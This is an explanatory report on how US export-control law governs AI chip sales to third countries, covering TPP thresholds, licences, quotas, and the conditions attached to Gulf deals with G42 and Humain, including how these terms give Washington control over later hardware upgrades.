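# US conditions on AI chip sales to third countries, and control over the hardware that follows

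## How US law reaches chips after they are sold abroad

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, the processors that companies run by the thousand in data centres to train and operate AI systems. China is the main target, but the restrictions also affect many third countries, meaning countries other than the US and China. Some of these can get the chips only under a conditional chip-access agreement, in which they make commitments such as cutting ties with Chinese suppliers or investing in the US. In return they gain compute, the processing power that the chips supply. Chips age fast, so a data centre that buys only once falls behind within a few years. An upgrade control is any rule or term that lets the US government decide whether a recipient may later add to its chips or replace them. It may be a clause in an agreement, or it may exist simply because the next purchase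 needs a licence.

The restrictions are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises the Commerce Department to regulate exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods and "dual-use" goods (those that also have military uses).

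The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change its rules quickly because the Act exempts them from the usual US requirements for advance notice, public comment and a delay before taking effect. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a July 2026 rule, took effect four days before its formal publication in the Federal Register. When companies asked for longer lead times, BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile parts.

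### Why a chip made in Taiwan may need an American licence

Nvidia designs its H100, a widely used AI chip, in California, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it. A server company needs a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship the chip to Riyadh, even if the chip never enters the United States.

BIS has jurisdiction over goods that are "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the regulations, includes anything located in the United States, anything of US origin wherever it is now, and foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US parts (25 per cent by value for most destinations). It also includes certain foreign goods that contain no US parts but are the "direct product" of US technology or software. Chips from Taiwan fall under this last provision, known as the foreign direct product rule.

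The rule applies to an AI chip, or a server built around one, based on what it is, how it was made and where it is going. The item must fall into a listed product class and meet one of two conditions. Either it is the direct product of listed technology or software subject to the EAR, or it comes from a plant in which a major component, such as an important machine, is the product of listed US technology. Chipmakers can hardly avoid meeting the second condition, since leading plants everywhere depend on American etching, deposition and inspection tools. In 2023 the rule covered chips bound for a few dozen countries, or for companies based in them. Since January 2025 it has covered chips bound for "any location worldwide", and the November 2026 rule on remote access kept that wording, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*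 (2026).

Chips can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. An exporter can normally send H100s to a German company in Germany without applying to BIS, although the chips remain subject to the EAR there. Because the jurisdiction is already worldwide, BIS can start requiring licences for another country by adding it to a list, as it did in November 2026 with Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, notes that the Secretary of Commerce may designate more countries.

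### Licences, exceptions and Country Groups

An export licence is permission from BIS for a particular transaction. The applicant names the goods, the parties and the intended use, and for AI chips also states their total processing power. BIS decides under a published review policy. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and a presumption of approval for most other destinations, including the Gulf. A presumption of approval sets no deadline, however, and officials can still ask for something before they approve a licence. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) recounts that approvals moved slowly, and that large ones for the Gulf came only in November 2025.

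A licence can also impose conditions that continue to apply after shipment. Part 736 of the EAR, in the copy on the trade site CustomsMobile, mentions licences from before July 2015 that restricted later movement of the goods to Cuba. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. It also requires the recipient to screen customers to prevent unauthorised parties from gaining remote access, which means using the chips over a network without owning or importing them.

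A licence exception lets anyone who meets its terms ship without applying for a licence. However, BIS's *Part 740* allows the bureau to revise, suspend or revoke any exception without notice on national security or foreign policy grounds, and to order back a shipment already at sea. For AI chips going to the more restricted countries, the December 2025 version left only a handful of exceptions available. One covers servicing and replacement parts, so a recipient may be able to have a failed component replaced without a new licence, but it does not cover expanding the data centre.

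Which rules apply depends largely on the Country Groups, the lists the EAR use to sort destinations. Group A:5 is the most favoured and includes most close US allies. The D groups face more restrictions: D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS did not draw up these lists with AI in mind, but it used them in 2023 to try to stop chips from reaching China through intermediaries. It extended the licence requirement to every country in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6, another favoured group. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) put the total at 43 countries. The United Arab Emirates came under chip licensing because it was in D:4.

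The controls apply to companies as well as places, so a firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country needs a licence for these chips wherever it operates. BIS confirmed this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Buyers in a favoured country group may also need a licence. The July 2026 rule moved the Emirates into A:5 but kept the chip licence requirement there for everyone except the Emirati government and a list of approved companies.

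### What counts as a new transaction after delivery

Under Part 734, US law still applies to chips after they reach a foreign data centre. Sending them on to another foreign country is a reexport. A "transfer (in-country)" is a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. A company in Kuala Lumpur makes such a transfer if it sells its servers to another company in Malaysia, or if it keeps them but puts them to a different end use. If the original export would have needed a licence, reexports and in-country transfers generally need authorisation too. Diversion is the movement of chips to a buyer or use that the US has not allowed.

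Compliance with these rules is hard to check. The 2018 Act authorises BIS to inspect goods abroad both before it grants a licence and after delivery, but its officials act "to the extent possible" in line with the host country's laws, and they need someone to let them into the building.

For years the definitions also left a gap, because a Chinese company that rents computing time in Malaysia neither moves a chip nor takes ownership of one. A&O Shearman describes such renting as a way Chinese firms used hardware they could not import. The November 2026 rule narrows the gap. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that under the rule, chips already installed abroad can need new authorisation if their operator begins to supply large amounts of compute to such companies.

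### How the rules measure a chip

To say which chips count as advanced, and how much compute is "large", the EAR use a figure called total processing performance, or TPP. The technical notes to entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the EAR's catalogue of controlled goods, define it:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and AI systems consist mostly of this kind of arithmetic. Bit length is the size of the numbers involved. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts one multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers already count this way in their data sheets, so one can multiply the advertised operations per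 second by the bit length. If the chip handles several number sizes, the highest result counts.

Nvidia gives the data-centre version of the H100 a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That is 494.5 MacTOPS, so:

2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824

The H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 in either case (for 8-bit, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832). Nvidia's headline speeds are double those used here because they assume a shortcut for data full of zeros, which the TPP definition excludes.

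The figure of 15,800 TPP per H100 can be checked independently. The November 2026 rule applies to data centres that supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from the embargoed group, and TechCrunch equated this threshold with about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That works out to 16,000 TPP per chip, which matches 15,800 after rounding.

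The 2023 rule put data-centre chips of 4,800 TPP or more in the most tightly controlled class. The H100, which went on sale in 2022, has more than three times that threshold, and Nvidia's later B200, at around 36,000 TPP, has more than seven times. Because the threshold is fixed and chips keep getting faster, a recipient cannot leave the licensing system by waiting for the next model. Limits on total TPP also allow fewer chips as each chip gets faster. A limit of 12,000,000 TPP allows about 760 H100s but only about 330 B200s.

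### An upgrade clause and a licensing system that does the same work

An express upgrade clause would be a term in an agreement such as "the recipient shall not add or replace chips without US consent". It would bind whoever signed the agreement for as long as the agreement ran, and it could cover hardware outside the EAR, such as a purely Chinese chip. It might protect the recipient too, if it specified when the US had to consent.

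Even without that clause, export licensing gives the US control over upgrades. If a recipient got its first chips under a licence for a stated quantity and two years later wants newer ones above the TPP line, the seller must apply again. BIS will decide under the rules then in force, and it may refuse, delay, or attach conditions that were not raised the first time. This control is weaker than the clause because it does not reach chips that the EAR do not cover, but stronger because the US can change it alone and it applies equally to recipients that never signed an agreement.

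Some arrangements fall between the two. The July 2026 rule lets the Emirati AI company G42 and its affiliate Core42 receive chips without a licence, but that approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. Although the rule contains no upgrade clause, the expiry date gives BIS influence over what the two companies can install after that date.

In either form, the control mainly affects future chip sales. BIS's May 2026 guidance, which restated the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad, did not require bona fide data-centre operators to stop using the chips they had, at least "until further notice". Part 734 can reach installed hardware in one way. Software keys that renew the right to use a device fall under the same controls as the device, and if BIS later imposes a licence requirement, subsequent keys also need a licence. This affects only chips that need such renewals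 to keep working.

### What is public

The parties have not published most conditional chip-access agreements. The licences are about as hard to see, because the 2018 Act requires BIS to withhold certain licensing information unless disclosure is in the national interest. Accounts of what a recipient promised therefore differ considerably in their weight as evidence. A legal text, such as a regulation, establishes what the law requires but may not cover private undertakings. An official summary, such as a government fact sheet, gives the terms that one party chose to announce. A press report may be the only source for a term, and it often relies on unnamed officials. From here on, this report labels each term as coming from a legal text, an official summary or a press report, and names the law firm when it cites a firm's digest of a rule.

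The extension of chip licensing to the Gulf took effect on 17 November 2023. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, on 15 January 2025 and announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Gulf deals also date from May 2025, and the approvals for G42 and the Saudi company Humain date from November 2025. The UAE rule took effect on 10 July 2026. The rule on remote access, which formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 19 November 2026.

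## What recipients have been asked to accept in exchange for chips

US officials have asked foreign buyers of AI chips for four kinds of commitment. Some concern political alignment, such as dropping Chinese suppliers or matching American export rules. Others concern security, covering how a data centre guards its chips and what it reports to Washington. Governments have also promised to invest in the United States, and some agreements specify which companies may own the chips or run cloud services on them. Most deals combine several of these commitments. The United Arab Emirates provides the most examples because its leading AI company, G42, began negotiating with Washington in 2023, before the larger Gulf deals.

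### Cutting ties with China

G42 is an Abu Dhabi holding company, founded in 2018, with businesses ranging from cloud computing to driverless cars. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the Emirates' national security adviser and the president's brother. The company had hardware from Huawei, a Chinese technology company under US sanctions, and a stake in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. The New York Times reported on G42's Chinese ties in November 2023. Within weeks, G42 said it was dropping its Chinese suppliers, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides" (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*). In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in exchange for a minority stake and a board seat (Microsoft, 2024).

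Evidence of what Washington demanded comes from press reports. In a Bloomberg story carried by the trade journal AJOT, people familiar with the talks described a 2023 understanding between G42 and BIS that G42 would pare back its presence in China or face possible punitive measures. According to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024), the Financial Times reported that G42 agreed to remove Huawei hardware from its AI infrastructure as part of the Microsoft deal. Bloomberg also reported that G42 was selling its Chinese stakes in exchange for assured access to American technology such as Nvidia chips.

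*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, instead treats the Huawei removal and the sales as voluntary decisions that went beyond G42's written agreement with Microsoft. G42 says it began turning towards American partners in 2022. These accounts can all be true, since officials may have set conditions in conversation that were never written into the contract. In that case, the contract would not oblige G42 to avoid Huawei, and Washington's main remedy if G42 returned to Huawei would be to hold up the next shipment of chips.

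In June 2024, Tarun Chhabra, then a White House technology adviser, called the Microsoft investment a "positive development" because it offered an alternative to Huawei in a region where the United States has a strong military and economic presence.

The reported demand applied to G42 but apparently not to the people behind it. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that a new investment vehicle, controlled by the same national security adviser, took over the Chinese holdings. The article recommends a broader condition restricting Emirati and Saudi investment in Chinese chip and AI companies. It also suggests asking Gulf governments to replace Chinese cloud services, such as the Tencent system behind an Emirati government platform.

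### The AI Diffusion Rule's offer to governments

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule set no national cap for 18 close allies and kept the presumption of denial for China and other embargoed countries. It allocated every other country 790,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027 combined. BIS would presume approval of licences until a country reached that figure and follow a policy of denial afterwards.

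At about 15,800 TPP per H100, the allocation comes to 50,000 H100s, the same figure the law firm Perkins Coie gives, or about 22,000 of Nvidia's faster B200s. The cap applied to the installed base, so chips that broke down or left the country no longer counted. A country at its limit could therefore replace old hardware but not add to its total computing power.

Under the legal text, a government could raise its allocation by up to 100 per cent by assuring the United States of "a commitment to protect" the chips in line with US national security interests. A White House fact sheet from the same month described a broader bargain, in which governments that aligned their export control, clean energy and technology security efforts with the United States could double their caps to 100,000 chips. The rule's explanation of the assurances does not mention clean energy, so a government that read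 both documents could not tell whether its energy policy was one of the conditions.

A government arrangement also opened a second, larger route. A data-centre company from outside the allied group could apply to become a National Validated End User, a status that let it import chips without separate licences. Its allocation was separate from the national cap and rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025, or about 40,000 H100s, to 5.064 billion in 2027, or about 320,000. This allocation applied per company in each country, and several companies could qualify in the same country. But the company's government had to have an arrangement with Washington, and the company could lose its status if either government cancelled that arrangement. BIS set the allocations to keep each company about twelve months behind the cluster of chips needed to train the most advanced AI models, so even a fully compliant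 recipient had to accept that lag.

The regulations include a list for countries that had given assurances and earned a higher cap. The list was blank in January 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740*, 2025) and still blank in July (CustomsMobile, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740*, 2025). The blank list is weak evidence that governments disliked the offer, because two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

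The State Department has since sought to align other countries through Pax Silica, an economic security initiative covering AI, computing and critical minerals. The Emirates signed its declaration on 14 January 2026, joining countries such as Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Singapore, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The embassy presents the signature as one of the commitments that give US regulators confidence, but mentions no number of chips in return. Membership does not guarantee easier access, since BIS later added licence requirements for five countries, including Singapore.

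### Security and reporting

The most detailed public list of security terms also dates from the AI Diffusion Rule. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* reproduces the conditions for companies seeking validated status, as they stood in the regulations in August 2026. An applicant had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based in China or other embargoed countries. It also had to follow US limits on investment in China as if it were an American company, which would have covered the kind of Chinese holdings that G42 sold.

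Other conditions applied to the buildings and the staff:

- The company had to report every February and August how many advanced chips it had at each site and what had become of any that it had lost, resold or moved.
- An accredited outside assessor had to certify each year that the data centres met a demanding US government security standard.
- The rooms holding the servers could have no windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, or an alarm system had to bring a response within 15 minutes.
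- Former employees of the Chinese government, military or intelligence services could not enter the site unescorted.
- BIS could audit records and facilities, and the company had to keep its records for five years.

The company also needed BIS's permission to train a closed AI model outside the allied group if the training used 10²⁶ or more computing operations. A company that broke the terms could lose its status and be refused further chips or licences. These terms show what officials wanted in early 2025. Chavez found no publicly reported case of a Gulf company obtaining the status by October 2025, so the terms are not evidence of what recipients would accept.

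G42 accepted security terms in a contract with Microsoft that has not been published. The companies call it the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, but they are its only parties. They wrote it in close consultation with the US and Emirati governments. Microsoft described it as binding and said it covered security, export compliance and responsible AI.

Chavez pieced together further details from public statements and press coverage. G42 would screen its customers and exclude Chinese ones. A joint committee of G42 and Microsoft would meet every quarter to check compliance. Breaches could lead to financial penalties, and disputes would go to arbitration in London, which gave Microsoft a remedy outside the Emirati courts. Microsoft had also considered isolating the chips and the trained AI models inside a "vault within a vault".

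The agreement appears to cover only systems that Microsoft operates within G42's data centres. G42 could run other projects, using other suppliers' technology, outside the agreement. In September 2024 the US government approved exports of advanced chips to a Microsoft-operated site in the Emirates and attached separate limits on access and use. Microsoft therefore enforced the contract, while BIS enforced the export licence.

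Less is public about Saudi Arabia. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs its main AI company, Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns. The evidence for Saudi government assurances is a draft US document that Reuters saw in March 2026. According to the Reuters story, which The Indian Express published as *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, the document stated that Washington had already required such assurances before the kingdom could buy advanced chips. The story does not describe the assurances.

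The main approvals came on 19 November 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, an Nvidia Blackwell chip. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list those requirements. It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that at least some details were still open when the department announced the approvals.

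Chavez had expected Gulf licences to ban Chinese technology and personnel, require logs that auditors could check, and give US officials inspection rights. The licences may contain such terms, but the Commerce statement confirms none of them. In January 2026 Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington research organisation, urged the department to publish the requirements so that chipmakers and data-centre operators could plan for them.

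An order of 35,000 chips is large for a single company. Even at the B200's lower rating of about 36,000 TPP each, the chips total about 1.26 billion TPP. The Diffusion Rule would have limited all ordinary licence holders in the Emirates to a combined 790 million over three years, unless the government gave assurances. But Soliman estimates that a data centre needs roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt of power capacity. By that estimate, the order would fill about 7 per cent of one gigawatt, so completing the five-gigawatt campus that G42 is building would take many more approvals.

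G42 has offered monitoring that goes beyond any published requirement. It is piloting a "Common Operating Picture", a system meant to give US partners a live view of who is using American chips in its clusters. The UAE Embassy says the system uses cryptography to track every workload. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, has called it a "voluntary framework". As with the Huawei removal, G42 has good reason to volunteer things that no document requires, because it needs repeated US approvals. BIS does not publish the licence conditions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system has since become one of them.

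### Investment in the United States

Investment became a prominent part of the bargain when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), describes a US-UAE agreement on AI in which the Emirates committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. The Emirates also promised to bring their national security regulations closer to those of the US and to prevent diversion of American technology. The summary gives no number of chips.

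Two unnamed sources told Reuters, in a story carried by Malay Mail, that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, starting in 2025. It would run at least through 2027 and perhaps until 2030, for 1.5 million to 3 million chips in total. G42 would receive a fifth of them, or 100,000 a year. The sources warned that the terms could still change. The 35,000 chips approved for G42 in November 2025 were about a third of its reported share for one year.

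The two accounts also differ on the investment. According to Reuters, G42 itself had to build a similar facility in the United States for each one it built at home. In the White House version, the Emirates have the obligation and can meet it by lending money or buying into someone else's project, which would be much easier than building. Under either version, the obligation grows with the recipient's computing capacity. If G42 completed all five gigawatts in Abu Dhabi, the Emirates would have to back at least as much capacity in the United States.

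The Emirates' $1.4 trillion investment pledge cannot all be counted as payment for chips. The country made the ten-year pledge in March 2025, two months before the AI agreement, and it also covers energy, manufacturing and biotechnology. The White House presents the AI agreement as supporting the pledge. When the November approvals came, the Emirati ambassador mentioned his country's US investments alongside them but did not describe the investments as a licence condition (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). In March 2026 the Commerce Department came closer to linking investment to chip sales, describing its Gulf chip deals as ones in which both Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had agreed to invest in the United States.

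Reuters also reported that a working group would later settle the security requirements and define an "advanced" chip. That definition could considerably change the value of the deal. A quota of 500,000 chips, unlike the Diffusion Rule's caps in TPP, provides more compute each time Nvidia releases a faster model. But if the definition covered only the Blackwell generation, a recipient would need new consent to move to the next generation, Rubin.

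### Who may own and operate the chips

In a data centre, one company may own the land and buildings, another may own the chips, and a third may run the cloud software through which customers use the chips. The Gulf agreements divide these roles differently, and the division affects how much control the host country gets with the hardware.

In the Emirates, the 2025 framework gave most of the operating roles to American companies. The reported quota reserved four-fifths of the chips for firms such as Microsoft and Oracle. The US Commerce Department's official summary, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), described a campus that G42 would build and run in partnership with several US companies. The campus's computing resources would go to "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon).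 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American companies will operate the data centers".

G42's 2024 agreement with Microsoft had already set a pattern for this. G42 owned and ran the physical data centre, while Microsoft ran the cloud system inside it. G42 also agreed to move its data platform and other essential infrastructure onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. This made G42 more dependent on Microsoft just after it had given up another foreign supplier.

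Saudi Arabia has a wider mix of arrangements. Amazon's cloud division and Humain announced that they would invest more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone" where Amazon would operate the cloud services. In a separate project, Humain planned to buy 18,000 GB300s from Nvidia and run the data centres itself. Chavez judges that this second project gives the host the most autonomy of the four Gulf ventures in the study. The November 2025 approvals likewise allowed G42 and Humain to buy chips in their own names. Gulf deals have therefore often, but not always, required an American operator.

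The Diffusion Rule would have influenced who owned the chips in each country by limiting where trusted companies could put theirs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) set out the limits for companies with a single worldwide authorisation. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, and could place no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with two million chips could have installed up to 140,000 in Brazil, nearly three times Brazil's basic national allocation as counted in H100s, but the company would have owned them.

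### The draft rules of March 2026

Early in 2026 the Trump administration considered turning terms like these into general rules, with heavier obligations for larger orders. A draft seen by Reuters would have applied worldwide, including to close allies that the Diffusion Rule had mostly exempted.

Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence. It could be exempt only if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer accepted software that prevented the chips from being linked into a cluster. Training a large AI model requires many chips working together, so the buyer could run smaller tasks but could not combine several small orders into a large training system. The Diffusion Rule had let most small buyers import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence or any such software.

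Foreign companies seeking up to 100,000 chips would need their government to give assurances to the US government. For installations of up to 200,000 chips, US export control officials might also visit the site. For 200,000 or more, the administration was considering requiring the foreign country to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

The Diffusion Rule capped the amount of compute a country could have, while the draft would have let a country buy more if it accepted heavier terms. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration security official now at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the draft could help prevent diversion to China. But he thought its worldwide licence requirement was too broad, and worried that officials wanted to use it as a bargaining tool with allies. The investment option gives some support to his concern,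 since investing in US data centres does not stop chips from being smuggled out of data centres abroad. The Commerce Department confirmed that officials were discussing how to formalise the approach of its Gulf agreements and rejected any return to the Diffusion Rule.

The department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026, after a government website had listed it as under review by other agencies on 26 February, Karen Freifeld reported for Reuters. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the official notice gave no explanation. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the rule "was always a draft", and a former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration.

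The Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to propose full packages of AI technology for export, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security then eased its chip rules for the United Arab Emirates in July and later added licence requirements for five other countries.

### Which terms are public

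The table lists the main terms and the best available source for each. The only terms with a public legal text come from the Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced.

| Term | Recipient | Source | Is the text public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce presence in China | G42 | Press report: AJOT | No |
| Remove Huawei hardware | G42 | Press report: SiliconANGLE | No |
| Exclude Chinese customers and accept penalties for breaches | G42, under its contract with Microsoft | Research study: Chavez | No |
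| Give government assurances in return for up to twice the chip cap | Countries outside the allied and embargoed groups | Legal text: Bureau of Industry and Security | Yes |
| Meet site security standards, count chips twice a year and allow audits | Companies seeking validated status | Legal text: CustomsMobile | Yes |
| Back US data centres as large and powerful as those at home | United Arab Emirates | Official summary: White House | No |
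| Leave four-fifths of imported chips to US companies | United Arab Emirates | Press report: Malay Mail | No |
| Let American companies operate the data centres | United Arab Emirates | Official summary: US Commerce Department | No |
| Give government assurances | Saudi Arabia | Press report: The Indian Express | No |
| Meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" | G42 and Humain | Official summary: US Commerce Department | No |
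| Accept heavier terms for larger orders | Buyers worldwide, under the withdrawn draft | Press report: The Indian Express | No |

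## How the United States keeps control over later hardware

A recipient can get its first chips through an agreement with Washington, but its access to later ones depends mostly on rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and can change. BIS can judge each order separately, cap what a buyer adds in a given period, or tie the licence requirement to a chip's speed. It can also approve a named company until a fixed date, or withhold new chips because of what an operator does with its old ones. Outsiders would not know if one of the unpublished agreements also contained an express upgrade clause, which would apply in addition to these rules.

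A hypothetical operator shows how these means differ. It runs 20,000 Nvidia H100s outside the United States and wants to replace them in 2028 with 20,000 of the newest chips. At 15,832 TPP per chip, the existing fleet totals about 317 million TPP. Nvidia's B300 already reaches about 54,000 TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If the 2028 chip reaches 100,000 TPP, which is a guess, the new fleet would total 2 billion TPP, more than six times the old one.

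### Approval order by order

Under ordinary licensing, the seller must submit a new application for each order. The operator keeps the chips it already has whatever BIS decides, but it puts up the building and contracts for electricity without any assurance that the chips to fill the building will arrive.

The process is harder for some destinations than for others. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries for which exporters needed licences before November 2026. The November 2026 rule on remote access added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers diversion risks. According to A&O Shearman, BIS presumes approval for countries in groups D:1 and D:4 and for the United Arab Emirates. It decides case by case for the five new countries. On paper, an order for Singapore therefore faces a stricter test than one for Saudi Arabia, which is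 in D:4.

According to National Law Review, BIS weighs the effect on US national security and foreign policy for the five countries, along with how effective each country's own export controls are and how well it coordinates with BIS on enforcement. Much of this is outside an operator's control, so a company in Kuala Lumpur with a clean record could lose its order because Malaysian officials failed to enforce export controls on other buyers' chips.

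Whether the seller needs a licence also depends on who owns the operator. If the imaginary operator is in Malaysia and its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, the seller can ship all 20,000 chips without a licence under the five-country requirement. It only has to send BIS a monthly report naming the parties and their parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. If the parent is Malaysian, the seller needs a licence to ship the same chips to the same building. The reports give BIS a running count of what American companies install in the five countries, which it would not otherwise get from unlicensed sales.

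An operator in Germany needs no licence for such an order today, as long as it is not Chinese-owned and does not rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. This could change by 2028, because the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. BIS chose the five countries for their diversion risk, so a country that becomes a smuggling route is more likely to be added than Germany.

### Quotas

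Under a quota, officials set the amount a country or company can buy in advance. A buyer that reaches the limit has to wait for the next period or ask for an increase. The quota lets the buyer plan ahead, which is hard when BIS judges each order separately, but it also limits how fast the buyer can grow.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, set its quotas in TPP, so a fixed quota would cover fewer chips as chips became more powerful. A buyer outside the embargoed countries could have received 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s, but it would be only 269 of the hypothetical 2028 chips, at about 100,000 TPP each.

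The rule's basic national allocation, 790 million TPP, would have limited the imaginary operator in the same way. Its H100s would already have used two-fifths of the allocation. If nobody else in the country had any advanced chips, the operator could have added 4,733 new ones while keeping its H100s running, or 7,900 after scrapping them. Those 7,900 would have had two and a half times the computing power of the old fleet, but the operator wanted 20,000. Only a company with validated status, which had a separate and much larger allocation, could have placed the full order. Even then, the published figures ran only to the end of 2027, so the operator would have had to wait for BIS to set new ones for a 2028 order.

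A quota counted in chips, like the one Reuters reported for the Emirates, has the opposite effect. Suppose the imaginary operator had a share of 5,000 chips a year under a similar deal. Replacing its fleet would take four years, but the first year's delivery would provide 500 million TPP, more than the entire old fleet.

### Thresholds that catch each new generation

BIS does not need to name new chips as they appear, because its control threshold stays fixed at 4,800 TPP. The imagined 2028 chip would have about 20 times that TPP, so it would be controlled from its first day of sale without any decision by an official. A buyer in a licensed country keeps unrestricted access only to chips too slow for the controls to cover.

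In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider licences for China and Macau case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a set limit. The rule, published in the Federal Register, gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,919, within half a per cent of the 21,000 ceiling, while Nvidia's B200 is far above it at 36,000. A Chinese buyer with a licence can therefore get more chips of an older generation, but falls further behind with each new generation unless BIS raises the ceiling.

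That ceiling does not apply to third countries, where the 4,800 threshold determines only whether a seller may need a licence. But BIS could write a similar ceiling into any licence or agreement. The imaginary operator could then keep adding H100s in 2028 but could not upgrade.

### The Emirates: approval by name, with an end date

On 10 July 2026 BIS eased export controls on the United Arab Emirates by moving the country into Country Group A:5. Chip sales to A:5 countries normally do not need a licence, but BIS kept the licence requirement in the Emirates for everyone not on a new list.

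BIS justified the change in the Federal Register mainly by citing the two countries' military and commercial ties. It credited the Emirates with a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. It also mentioned Emirati investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States and the country's own export controls. None of these reasons concerns how G42 guards its chips, so the favourable treatment seems to depend on relations between the two governments at least as much as on security inside the data centres.

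The rule, a legal text, sorts recipients in the Emirates as follows:

| Recipient | Does the seller need a licence for AI chips? | End date of the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | None stated |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | No | 6 April 2027, absent notice from BIS |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No | None stated |
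| MGX, an Emirati company | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | Not applicable |
| State-owned corporations, government contractors and all other companies | Yes, unless BIS adds them to the list | Not applicable |

The exemption applies only if the company taking delivery and every end user are on the list. For example, G42 cannot use it to bring in servers for a state-owned oil company, because the oil company would be an unlisted end user. Unlike G42, the eight American companies can also import a wider range of controlled goods without individual licences, including thermal cameras for guarding a data centre.

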